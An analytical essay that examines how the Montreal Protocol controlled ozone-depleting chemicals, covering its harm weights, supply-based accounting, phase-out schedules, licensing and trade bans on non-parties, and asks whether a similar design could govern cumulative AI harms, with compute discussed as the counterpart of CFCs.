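# The Montreal Protocol's short list of controlled chemicals as a model for governing AI harms with many small causes

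## What is a type-2b harm, and was ozone depletion one?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which countries limit, and in most cases end, the production and use of a short list of industrial chemicals. Those chemicals were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every country eventually signed the treaty (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). It controlled the chemicals where they were produced and traded, and placed no restrictions on the owners of refrigerators and spray cans.

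Some of the harms that people expect from artificial intelligence (AI) would come from the combined effect of many users, none of whom does much damage alone. Whether a treaty like the Montreal Protocol could limit such harms depends first on exactly what they have in common. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this pattern in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and called it type-2b.

### Bostrom's definition

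Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, some are grey, and one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. "By default" means in a world roughly like today's, which Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. There, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people act from a wide range of motives, prominently self-interest.

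A black ball could do damage in several ways. In a type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it, as if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to, as nuclear powers would if striking first were safe. In a type-2b vulnerability, "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action", and the combined damage devastates civilization. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, where ordinary driving, farming and power generation would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

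Nobody in that last story intends harm. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive cars chose to. The incentive behind a type-2b harm therefore has to appeal to nearly everyone, which in practice means money, status or convenience.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In a population of about eight billion, 15 per cent is some 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output had mostly recovered within a few years.

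Hardly anyone who worries about the cumulative effects of AI has shown that they would be as devastating as Bostrom's definition requires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "systemic" risks, which arise as AI spreads through social and economic systems and which no single actor intends. One of its examples is people slowly losing the ability to tell truth from fiction as machine-made content accumulates. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes of misinformation polluting the public commons, and wonders about a danger tax on AI, like a carbon tax. Both cases fit Bostrom's pattern, but the size of the total harm is unknown. In a *type-2b vulnerability*, many actors follow ordinary incentives and each does a small amount of damage, which adds up to devastation. Claims about AI nearly always concern a *type-2b structure*,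 which is the same pattern whatever the damage adds up to.

### How small a temptation is enough

Bostrom uses a simple model to show how small an incentive could lead people to devastate civilization. In the model, almost everyone can take some private action that saves them a fraction X of their yearly income, and civilization is devastated if half the world's population takes it. Few people take the action when X is zero, but more do as X rises, and at some value half the population does. Bostrom thinks that value is small, "perhaps less than 1 per cent", which would be less than $400 for someone who earns $40,000 a year.

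Greater altruism would raise the threshold, but it would not help much. If people worldwide became altruistic enough to double it from 1 to 2 per cent, that would avert disaster only where the action saves people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income. Any technology that saves them more would still lead to disaster.

The 1 per cent figure is a guess. Bostrom supports it by noting how little most people give to global charity, but concedes that the inference may fail, because people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. The argument would still hold if the figure were fairly far off. If the true threshold were 5 per cent, plenty of useful technologies could still exceed it.

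The same arithmetic applies to regulation. X falls for everybody at once when a rule makes the damaging action more expensive or when a cheap substitute becomes available, even if nobody's character improves.

Regulators can also tolerate some cheating when damage accumulates slowly. In Bostrom's climate example, the authorities can penalize polluters after they emit, and can miss a few without much harm. With a type-1 harm, a single missed person may be enough to cause the disaster. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving the emissions of a gas, by contrast, halves the amount added to the air. An imperfect treaty is therefore worth having for a type-2b harm, though it might not be for homemade bombs.

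This tolerance has limits. Bostrom also imagines a mob that keeps growing because it kills whoever refuses to join. When damage leads to more damage in this way, stronger surveillance and social control could matter a great deal. Even a state with perfect control over its own polluters may prefer to let other states bear the cost of cutting back, and agreement between states might solve that problem where policing does not.

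### Restricting the ingredients

Restricting access to "requisite materials, instruments, and infrastructure" is the closest to the Montreal Protocol of the countermeasures Bostrom considers. Bostrom calls it a great way to deal with some threats. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, since a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA to order, so that synthesis machines need not be sold to everybody.

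Bostrom argues that the method fails when too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or when the ingredients are already widespread by the time someone discovers the danger. In his scenario where bombs are easy to make, the authorities would have to confiscate glass and batteries, and they could not realistically ban metal.

The ozone-destroying chemicals do not fit fully on either side of that line. They were used throughout the economy, but a few companies in a few countries made them, and their users needed cold food or a working spray can rather than the chemicals themselves. Fossil fuels are closer to the glass and metal. The essay *the success and failure of the montreal protocol* argues that governments could phase out one group of industrial gases without changing much else, while dealing with climate change means altering how societies produce their energy. So it matters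 less how many places use an ingredient than how many cannot manage without it. Whether the protocol is a good model for AI therefore depends a good deal on how many places could manage without the candidate ingredients.

### Ozone depletion against the definition

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They date from 1928, and over the following decades manufacturers put them into refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans, partly because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine atoms.

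What follows is a cycle of two reactions:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a single oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine. Because the chlorine is not used up, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction stops the cycle. This is why quantities of gas that were tiny compared with the atmosphere could matter.

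The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the prediction in 1974. Eleven years later, the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica thinned severely every southern spring. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the readings were so far outside the expected range that the team at first suspected its instruments were faulty.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which no government ever regulates ozone-depleting substances and their production grows by 3 per cent a year. They coupled atmospheric chemistry, radiation and air circulation in one model, so that a change in any of them could affect the others. The simulated world loses 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Large losses near the poles, which are seasonal in reality, last all year.

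Ozone loss in that world is gradual for decades and then becomes much worse within five years. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero by 2058, once the air there has cooled enough for the kind of chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. Bostrom mentions delayed and abrupt effects of this sort among the things that would make a climate problem more dangerous.

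Ozone depletion almost certainly fits the definition of a type-2b harm. A great many people bought refrigerators or cans of hairspray for everyday reasons, and each added a tiny amount of chlorine to the air.

It is less clear that the harm would have been devastating. Newman and colleagues estimated changes in ozone, temperature and radiation. Showing that doubled ultraviolet radiation would lead to 1.2 billion deaths, or to the loss of half of world output, would take further evidence about cancers, crops, marine life and how far people could adapt. Their baseline is also pessimistic because it assumes eighty years of uninterrupted growth. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States had all introduced their own rules before the treaty, so that was not the most likely future even without a global agreement.

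A second difficulty is that a type-2b vulnerability is, by definition, a state of technology that leads to devastation under the semi-anarchic default condition, yet governments dealt with CFCs while that condition held. They did it by negotiating a treaty, without a world government or mass surveillance. Either the world got lucky or ozone depletion was never a type-2b vulnerability in the strict sense. Some people at the time would have said the world got lucky. Many economists had believed that states could not solve a collective action problem of this kind, and Richard Stolarski, who co-wrote the simulation study, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

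Bostrom never classes the real ozone problem as type-2b. He mentions the Montreal Protocol in two of the paper's endnotes. In one, he cites it as a success, in contrast to the poor record on global warming. In the other, he imagines a world in which industry had used CFCs on a far greater scale, with delayed and dramatic effects on the climate, and offers this as a more realistic version of the "worse global warming" story. He apparently had to make the real problem bigger for it to be a good example of a type-2b vulnerability.

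The Protocol is therefore evidence about harms with a type-2b structure that states could still handle through ordinary diplomacy. This class is smaller than the one Bostrom warns about, but it quite possibly includes most cumulative AI harms.

### The comparison with AI

Applying the Montreal design to AI requires an equivalent of CFCs. The usual candidate is *compute*, meaning computing power, measured in operations or in hours of use of specialised chips. Developers use compute for *training*, which builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called *inference*, and every answer or image takes a little more compute. A small number of companies do most of the very large training runs, but inference happens wherever people use AI, and many small harms would accumulate there. An *open-weight model*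 is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it, with or without the developer's knowledge.

People have been comparing the Protocol with AI governance since at least 2023. That October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to halt unchecked work on the most advanced AI, cited the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent. The precedent fits oddly because MAGIC addresses the danger from a few very capable systems, not from millions of small contributions, and would leave most existing AI development alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also cites the Protocol's text, alongside nuclear arms treaties. Scholars who design international AI institutions have drawn on many other models, including civil aviation, climate science panels, the CERN physics laboratory and arms control,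 according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

Writers on related subjects have come closer to the diffuse case. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) applies the treaty's mix of incentives and penalties to cyber threats. *Lessons from Ozone* ends with the "cognitive pollution" of social media, and argues that age checks adopted country by country will make no difference to it. This problem has a type-2b structure, though the post doesn't use the term or identify what a treaty would control in place of chemicals.

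Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum debated the comparison in September 2024, after Tom Dlal posted a note marking the treaty's anniversary and calling it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One objected that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, very few plants and easy substitutes. The commenter added that people wrongly treat it as a hopeful sign for much harder problems such as climate and AI. Another replied that AI was also a concentrated industry, with a handful of leading laboratories, then all in one country, and that governments could pause it for a while without great difficulty.

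The reply is fair if the worry is the next frontier model, but it is weaker for harms that build up through use. Pausing the laboratories would stop new training runs but not the use of existing models, and no laboratory can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

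## How did a treaty reach so many emitters by listing eight chemicals?

Governments first tried to limit CFCs by banning their use in spray cans. In 1974, spray cans accounted for 62 per cent of US use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share was 66 per cent, according to Bohm's *Controlling refrigerant uses chlorofluorocarbons*. Many of the cans held deodorant or hairspray, which manufacturers could sell with another propellant or a pump. Sweden was the first country to announce a ban, in January 1978, according to EarthSky. American regulators, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ordered theirs two months later.

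### Why banning spray cans was not enough

The American ban covered a very large number of small sources. Shops in the United States sold 2.4 billion aerosol containers a year, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) expected a ban to affect between a third and a half of them. The ban still cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 per cent and eliminated nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption, according to the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). Manufacturers who had switched early deserve some of the credit. Releases from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

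Meanwhile, other uses grew, mainly refrigeration, foam and solvents, and by 1985 the United States was using more CFCs than it had before 1974. International sales followed a similar path. The table sums the figures in *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), both from the UNFCCC, the UN's climate change body.

| Use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 1976 (tonnes) | 1986 (tonnes) | Change |
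|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol propellant | 432,275 | 224,076 | −48% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 154,721 | 224,143 | +45% |
| Closed-cell foam (mostly insulation) | 58,514 | 167,694 | +187% |
| Open-cell foam (such as cushions) | 53,434 | 85,659 | +60% |
| Other | 51,617 | 46,939 | −9% |
| Total | 750,561 | 748,511 | −0.3% |

Sales fell by a fifth between 1976 and 1982, then rose back to their 1976 level. The UNFCCC does not state which producers it counted, so the totals may be incomplete. The figures also do not show that the bans caused the growth in foam and refrigeration. Demand for both was probably rising anyway, and without the bans the 1986 total would presumably have been higher. But a ban on one use does not limit total sales, and the effect on the ozone layer depends on the total.

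It is also hard to guess which use to ban next. Bohm expected refrigeration to be the main use left if more countries banned aerosols, but by 1986 the two kinds of foam together had overtaken it.

Rules about uses also depend on fine distinctions between products. The American ban applied to CFCs as propellants, so companies could still put them in sprays as solvents or active ingredients, as the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) explains. When the EPA returned to the subject in 1993 with a wider ban on nonessential products, it had to consider plastic party streamers, noise horns and pepper sprays for repelling bears. (It banned the first two and exempted the third.)

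### Eight chemicals, each with a weight

The Montreal negotiators listed chemicals instead of uses. The original treaty's *controlled substances* were five CFCs and three halons, related compounds that contain bromine and are good at putting out fires. *Annex A*, from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the Protocol, gives each one an *ozone-depleting potential*, or ODP.

| Group | Chemical | ODP |
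|---|---|---|
| I | CFC-11 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-12 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 |
| I | CFC-114 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 |
| II | Halon-1211 | 3.0 |
| II | Halon-1301 | 10.0 |
| II | Halon-2402 | 6.0 |

A chemical's ODP is how much ozone a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Halon-1301 has an ODP of 10, so a tonne of it counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. ODP is an example of a *harm weight*, meaning the harm that one unit of a listed input does.

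With these weights, one limit can cover several chemicals. A country multiplies its yearly tonnage of each chemical by the ODP and adds up the results within each group. The sum is its *calculated level*, in ODP-tonnes:

calculated level = Σ (tonnes of each chemical × its ODP)

The weights do not have to be exact. According to a note to Annex A, they are estimates that the parties, the countries bound by the treaty, are expected to revise. For some chemicals that the parties listed later, scientists could offer only a wide range. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* gives a range of 0.007 to 0.23 for HCFC-233, a family of compounds. Countries must use the highest figure in such a range, so a company that wants to sell the chemical has a reason to find out whether the true value is lower.

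### What countries count

Each country has to limit two yearly totals, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* defines:

- *Production* is the amount of a listed chemical that the country makes, minus any that it destroys by an approved method and any that goes entirely into making other chemicals. Recycled material does not count.
- *Consumption* is production plus imports minus exports.

The Canada Gazette (1999) points out that consumption in this sense means supply, not use. A government therefore needs only the records of its chemical plants and customs service, so nobody has to measure how much CFC escapes from a particular refrigerator.

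The total excludes destroyed chemicals because they never reach the air. It excludes recycled chemicals because they were counted when a factory first made them, and counting them again would penalize people for recovering them. It also excludes *feedstock*, which a factory turns into other chemicals, because it should not escape, though in practice some does. The 1987 definition, in an earlier version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, subtracted only the destroyed amounts. The parties excluded feedstock and recycled material at their first meeting, in 1989, in what is now the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/12B*.

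Chemicals inside finished products do not count either, but the country that filled the products has already counted them. If a factory fills a million refrigerators with CFC-12 and exports them, the CFC-12 stays in the exporting country's total. The country that buys the refrigerators reports none of it, so its customs officers do not have to work out how much gas is in each one.

The parties still needed a way to tell a product from a container of chemical. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/12A* sets out the test they agreed on at their 1989 meeting, which is based on the container's purpose. If the chemical is meant to be used by releasing it from the container, as with a spray can or a fire extinguisher, the container is a product. If someone must first transfer the chemical into other equipment, it is a bulk chemical and falls under the controls. This applies regardless of size, to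 a 400-gram cylinder of refrigerant for topping up air conditioners as well as a 40-tonne rail tank car.

These definitions let countries estimate emissions without inspecting users. Nearly all the CFC that goes into equipment eventually leaks out unless someone destroys it, so supply and emissions are about equal over a long enough period. Hairspray releases its gas at once, while insulating foam can hold it for decades. Adding up every country's consumption also gives world production, because one country's exports are another's imports and cancel out.

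In the United States, the national limit reached users through prices. The EPA divided the country's allowance among producers and importers according to their 1986 levels, let them trade their shares, and required quarterly reports. Congress added a tax on CFC sales in 1990. Users did not need a permit, but they paid more as supplies shrank. The EPA expected CFCs to become "scarce and expensive" even for uses that no rule banned. In Bostrom's model, the private saving from doing the harmful thing fell for every user at once.

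By early 1993, American production of the most damaging chemicals was over 40 per cent below the Protocol's limits. The treaty was not the only cause, because the tax and a stricter domestic law also discouraged production.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 1986, the base year for CFCs, a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113. It also imports 100 tonnes of CFC-115 and exports 200 tonnes of CFC-12. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, its calculated levels in ODP-tonnes are:

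- Production: (1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400
- Imports: 100 × 0.6 = 60
- Exports: 200 × 1.0 = 200
- Consumption: 1,400 + 60 − 200 = 1,260

A limit of 25 per cent then allows consumption of 315 ODP-tonnes and production of 350.

The country may decide which gases make up the 315. It could keep 315 tonnes of CFC-12 and give up everything else, or keep about 394 tonnes of CFC-113 instead (394 × 0.8 ≈ 315). It could also keep 250 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 200, and use the other 115 on CFC-12. If electronics companies are struggling to replace CFC-113 as a cleaning fluid while refrigerator makers have found a substitute for CFC-12, that last mixture may be the cheapest. The treaty's negotiators did not need to know in advance which industries would find substitutes or which mixture would be cheapest.

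This freedom applies only within each group. A country cannot make up for excess CFCs by cutting halons, which have their own limit. If the two groups shared one limit, cutting one tonne of halon-1301 would allow ten more tonnes of CFC-12.

Countries can also trade production limits with each other, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limit. The 1987 treaty gave this right only to countries that produced less than 25,000 tonnes a year, and the parties later extended it to everyone. Two countries whose factories are running at half capacity can therefore close one and run the other at full capacity.

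### From a freeze to a phase-out

The first schedule was modest. The 1987 text, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs and then cut them to half, but only to freeze those of halons. The parties tightened both schedules in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The percentages below show how much of its base level a country could still produce or consume.

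| Schedule | CFCs in Annex A | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero from 1994 |
| Article 5 countries | 100% from July 1999, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007, zero from 2010 | 100% from 2002, 50% from 2005, zero from 2010 |

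*Article 5 countries* are developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the Annex A chemicals per person. They had ten years beyond the London deadlines to comply. Their baseline was also later, and was the lower of their average consumption from 1995 to 1997 and 0.3 kilograms per person. The Copenhagen acceleration did not apply to them, so their CFC phase-out came 14 years after the industrial countries'.

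Industrial countries did not stop production completely in 1996 either. The consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), allowed them to keep making CFCs for the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 countries. That allowance shrank from 2003 and ended in 2010.

The 1987 text also made the cut to 50 per cent automatic. Stopping it would have required a two-thirds vote by countries that also accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

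### Tightening the limits and adding to the list

The parties took less than three years to go from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out, largely because evidence of ozone loss kept mounting. The treaty requires regular scientific assessments. According to the EPA, the first, in 1989, found that winter ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 3 to 5 per cent between 1969 and 1986. The next, in December 1991, also found losses in spring and summer at middle latitudes in both hemispheres. Within a year, the parties brought the phase-out forward.

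The parties could respond quickly because they did not need a new treaty each time. An *adjustment* lets them change the ODP of a listed chemical or the size and timing of the cuts. The Secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote is enough. In 1987 the majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave large consumers more influence. The majority now has to include a majority of Article 5 countries and a majority of the others.

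An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification by parliaments. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice. This is a lot for a state to agree to in advance, and it made a weak first agreement much less of a problem.

Adding a chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), in October 2016. It took effect in 2019, and ten years after its adoption, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

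At the London meeting, the parties adjusted the limits on the original eight chemicals and amended the treaty to add ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Later amendments added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the fumigant methyl bromide, and eventually HFCs.

HCFCs were a common replacement for CFCs. Most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere, and HCFC-22, with an ODP of 0.055, does about an eighteenth of the damage of CFC-12 per tonne. The parties therefore allowed some HCFC use at first. They limited each industrial country to its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, both in ODP-tonnes. For a country that had consumed 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, the 2.8 per cent came to 28 ODP-tonnes, or about 509 tonnes of HCFC-22. Because the limit was weighted by ODP, industry could replace about half of its old tonnage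 while doing a small fraction of the harm.

Industrial countries then had to cut their HCFCs to zero by 2020, apart from a small allowance for uses such as servicing old equipment. Article 5 countries have until 2030. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) originally set their deadline at 2040, but a later adjustment brought it forward.

Methyl bromide was added to the list because the 1991 assessment put its ozone depletion potential at 0.6, the same as CFC-115. Researchers had previously thought its effect on ozone was insignificant. Industrial countries had to end most production and consumption by 2005, but the limits don't cover methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipment.

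HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, largely because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. The Protocol had helped to create this demand by restricting those chemicals. To control HFCs, the parties kept the method of multiplying each gas's tonnage by a weight, but changed the weight to the gas's global warming potential, which compares its warming effect with that of carbon dioxide.

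The HFC schedule is a *phase-down*, which ends at a reduced level, whereas a *phase-out* ends at zero. Most industrial countries must cut HFCs to 15 per cent of their base level by 2036. Developing countries must reach 20 per cent by 2045 or 15 per cent by 2047, depending on their group.

The annexes now contain just over a hundred entries, if each family of closely related HCFCs counts as one. Far fewer are important in trade, and Annex C identifies only eight HCFCs as the most commercially viable. Listing the obscure ones too prevents producers from avoiding the controls by switching to a closely related chemical.

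### Exemptions and licences

In 1992, the parties brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1996 and agreed on a procedure for users who could not find a substitute in time. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. The country must also have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks must be insufficient.

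A government nominates a use for exemption, a panel of technical and economic experts reviews it, and the parties decide how much to allow. Inhalers for people with asthma were one of the main exemptions for CFCs. So the parties did judge individual uses, but only the few that remained when a limit reached zero, and the applicant had to show that no alternative would work.

Imports also need close attention, because a country's consumption figure depends on accurate customs records. Since 2000, countries that have accepted the treaty's licensing article have had to license all imports and exports of the ozone-depleting chemicals on the list. Licences cover used and recycled material as well as new, because otherwise a smuggler could label new CFCs as recycled, and no country would count them in its production total.

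Licensing remains a weak point. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties discussed better licensing, better data and measures against illegal trade at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, but could not agree on a decision. They will return to the matter in 2027.

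## What did the trade restrictions and the payments add?

Limits on what members make and import do not apply to countries that never join. Most of the Protocol's present members, 151 countries, joined after it took effect in 1989, according to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a statistical study of environmental treaties. If the early members had only cut their own supply, a chemical company could have moved its CFC plant to a non-member country and sold the output back to its old customers. That country would also have benefited from a thicker ozone layer without giving up cheap refrigerants.

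The treaty dealt with this by restricting members' trade with *non-parties*, the states that its controls do not bind (Article 4). It also gave developing countries that joined extra time to comply and, from 1991, money.

### The bans on trade with outsiders

The first ban covers the chemicals themselves. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing the original eight chemicals from non-parties by January 1990 and exporting them to non-parties by January 1993. Similar bans, with their own dates, applied to most of the chemicals added later. A country outside the treaty could therefore no longer sell these chemicals to parties or buy them from parties.

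The export ban was weaker at first. The 1987 wording, in an earlier version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, applied only to Article 5 countries. Industrial countries could keep exporting to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, so each tonne exported to a non-party reduced the amount they could supply at home.

A second ban covers products that contain the chemicals, because nobody counts the CFC-12 inside a refrigerator that comes from a country outside the treaty. The parties had to draw up a list of these products, which includes refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and portable fire extinguishers. Parties that did not object to the list had a year to stop importing the listed products from non-parties.

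The negotiators also considered a third ban, on products made *with* the chemicals but not containing them. Electronics companies, for example, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, none of which stayed on the finished boards. The parties had until January 1994 to decide whether such a ban could work. In 1993 they concluded in *Decision V/17* (Ozone Secretariat) that it was "not feasible" at that stage, and they asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), their expert advisory group, to review the question regularly.

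The decision mentions the panel's work but gives no reasons. The obvious difficulty is that a customs officer can find CFC-12 in a refrigerator, but cannot tell which of two identical circuit boards a factory washed in CFC-113. The importing country would have had to trust the factory's records or send inspectors abroad. (Text or software that an AI model produces has the same property, since nothing in it shows which chips did the work.)

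Article 4 also makes it harder for the industry to move to countries outside the treaty. Parties must discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals. They may not offer new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party to produce them. For example, a company from a party country could not get its government to insure a new project to build a CFC plant in a non-party country.

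### Exceptions, and what they suggest about the aims

A country can stay outside the protocol and keep trading with members if it submits data showing that it complies fully with the control schedules and Article 4, and a meeting of the parties finds that it does. Complying with Article 4 means refusing to trade with other outsiders, so the country cannot act as a go-between.

Other treaties show why that condition is useful. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) compares the Protocol with CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. CITES members may accept a non-party's paperwork if it is comparable to the convention's own permits. Wildlife traders began routing animals and plants through non-parties to make illegal trade look legal. In 1994 the members responded by accepting this paperwork only from non-parties that had told the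 CITES secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for it.

The limits on technology and subsidies also exempt equipment that helps to contain, recover, recycle or destroy the chemicals, develop substitutes, or cut emissions in some other way. A government could therefore subsidize the sale of a refrigerant recovery machine to a non-party, but not the sale of a CFC plant.

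Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the trade measures were meant to get as many countries as possible to join, by denying non-members a competitive advantage and discouraging companies from moving CFC production to those countries. Negotiators have since disagreed about the main aim. Some thought it was wider membership, while others thought it was to keep the industry from moving and regarded wider membership as a side effect.

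The exceptions fit the second view better, because a negotiator who cared only about membership would have had no reason to spare a country that cut its CFCs but didn't sign. The exceptions may also have made the bans easier to defend under world trade law. De Anzizu argues that trade rules allow a treaty to restrict trade with non-members, but that the restrictions should match those between members. Otherwise they could count as discrimination or protectionism.

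### How a trade ban can tip countries into joining

The economist Scott Barrett argued that each government is tempted to leave the work to others, and that trade bans change this decision by making it more expensive to stay out as more countries join.

Suppose joining leaves a country 3 units worse off, after counting the gains from its own cuts. If it stays out, trade restrictions leave it worse off by 10 units multiplied by the share of its trade partners that have joined.

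| Share of trade partners inside | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 | Stay out |
| 20% | 2 | 3 | Stay out |
| 40% | 4 | 3 | Join |
| 100% | 10 | 3 | Join |

The country joins once the share passes 30 per cent. If other countries are in the same position, each one that joins raises the cost of staying out, and the rest follow. No country then wants to leave, because leaving would save 3 and cost 10. But a treaty that starts with 20 per cent could lose its members, even though the same countries would all stay if they had all joined.

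A treaty of this kind must start with a large enough group of countries. The Protocol's entry rule helped, because the treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A group of that size was probably past the tipping point for many countries, although a share of consumption is not the same as a share of trade.

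The threshold is the cost of joining divided by the cost of total exclusion, here 3 ÷ 10. The ban therefore works poorly on a country that can make the chemicals itself and sells few of the listed products abroad. If total exclusion costs such a country only 2, it will stay out however many others join.

If a fund pays 2 of the 3 that joining costs, the remaining cost is 1, and the same country joins once half of its trade partners have joined (1 ÷ 2). An importer that loses 10 from exclusion then joins once 10 per cent of its partners have, instead of 30 per cent. Extra time has a similar effect because it also makes joining cheaper.

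The example assumes that members will enforce the ban, but they also lose some trade by doing so, at least until everyone has joined.

### Did countries join because of trade?

If Barrett is right, each ratification should make the next more likely, and participation would be what economists call a *strategic complement*. Under ordinary free-riding it would be a *strategic substitute*, because one country's cuts give the others less reason to make their own. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, uses ratification dates to estimate a model that allows for both possibilities, in which governments decide in each period whether to join.

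Wagner's model also lets the net benefit of membership rise over time. Any such study must allow for this, because cheaper substitutes and worse news about the ozone layer could have produced a rush of ratifications even if no government cared what the others did. In an earlier study of the Protocol (2003), Beron and colleagues found no sign that countries' ratifications influenced one another. They also disputed that the trade measures had made the treaty more attractive.

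The effect of the trade restrictions on membership is hard to separate from the effects of the payments and the science, although supporters of trade measures, including de Anzizu, often cite the Protocol's universal membership as evidence. The import ban began in January 1990, the parties agreed that June to pay developing countries, and the scientific findings grew more alarming throughout this period. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both the first ban and the agreement on payments.

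Later amendments offer a somewhat cleaner test. A country that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added. For instance, a country that had joined the Protocol but not the London Amendment could trade CFCs with members, but not methyl chloroform. Even so, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) reports that industrial countries took an average of 4.4 years to ratify the London Amendment, and Article 5 countries 7.8 years. The amendment did not reach universal ratification until 2012.

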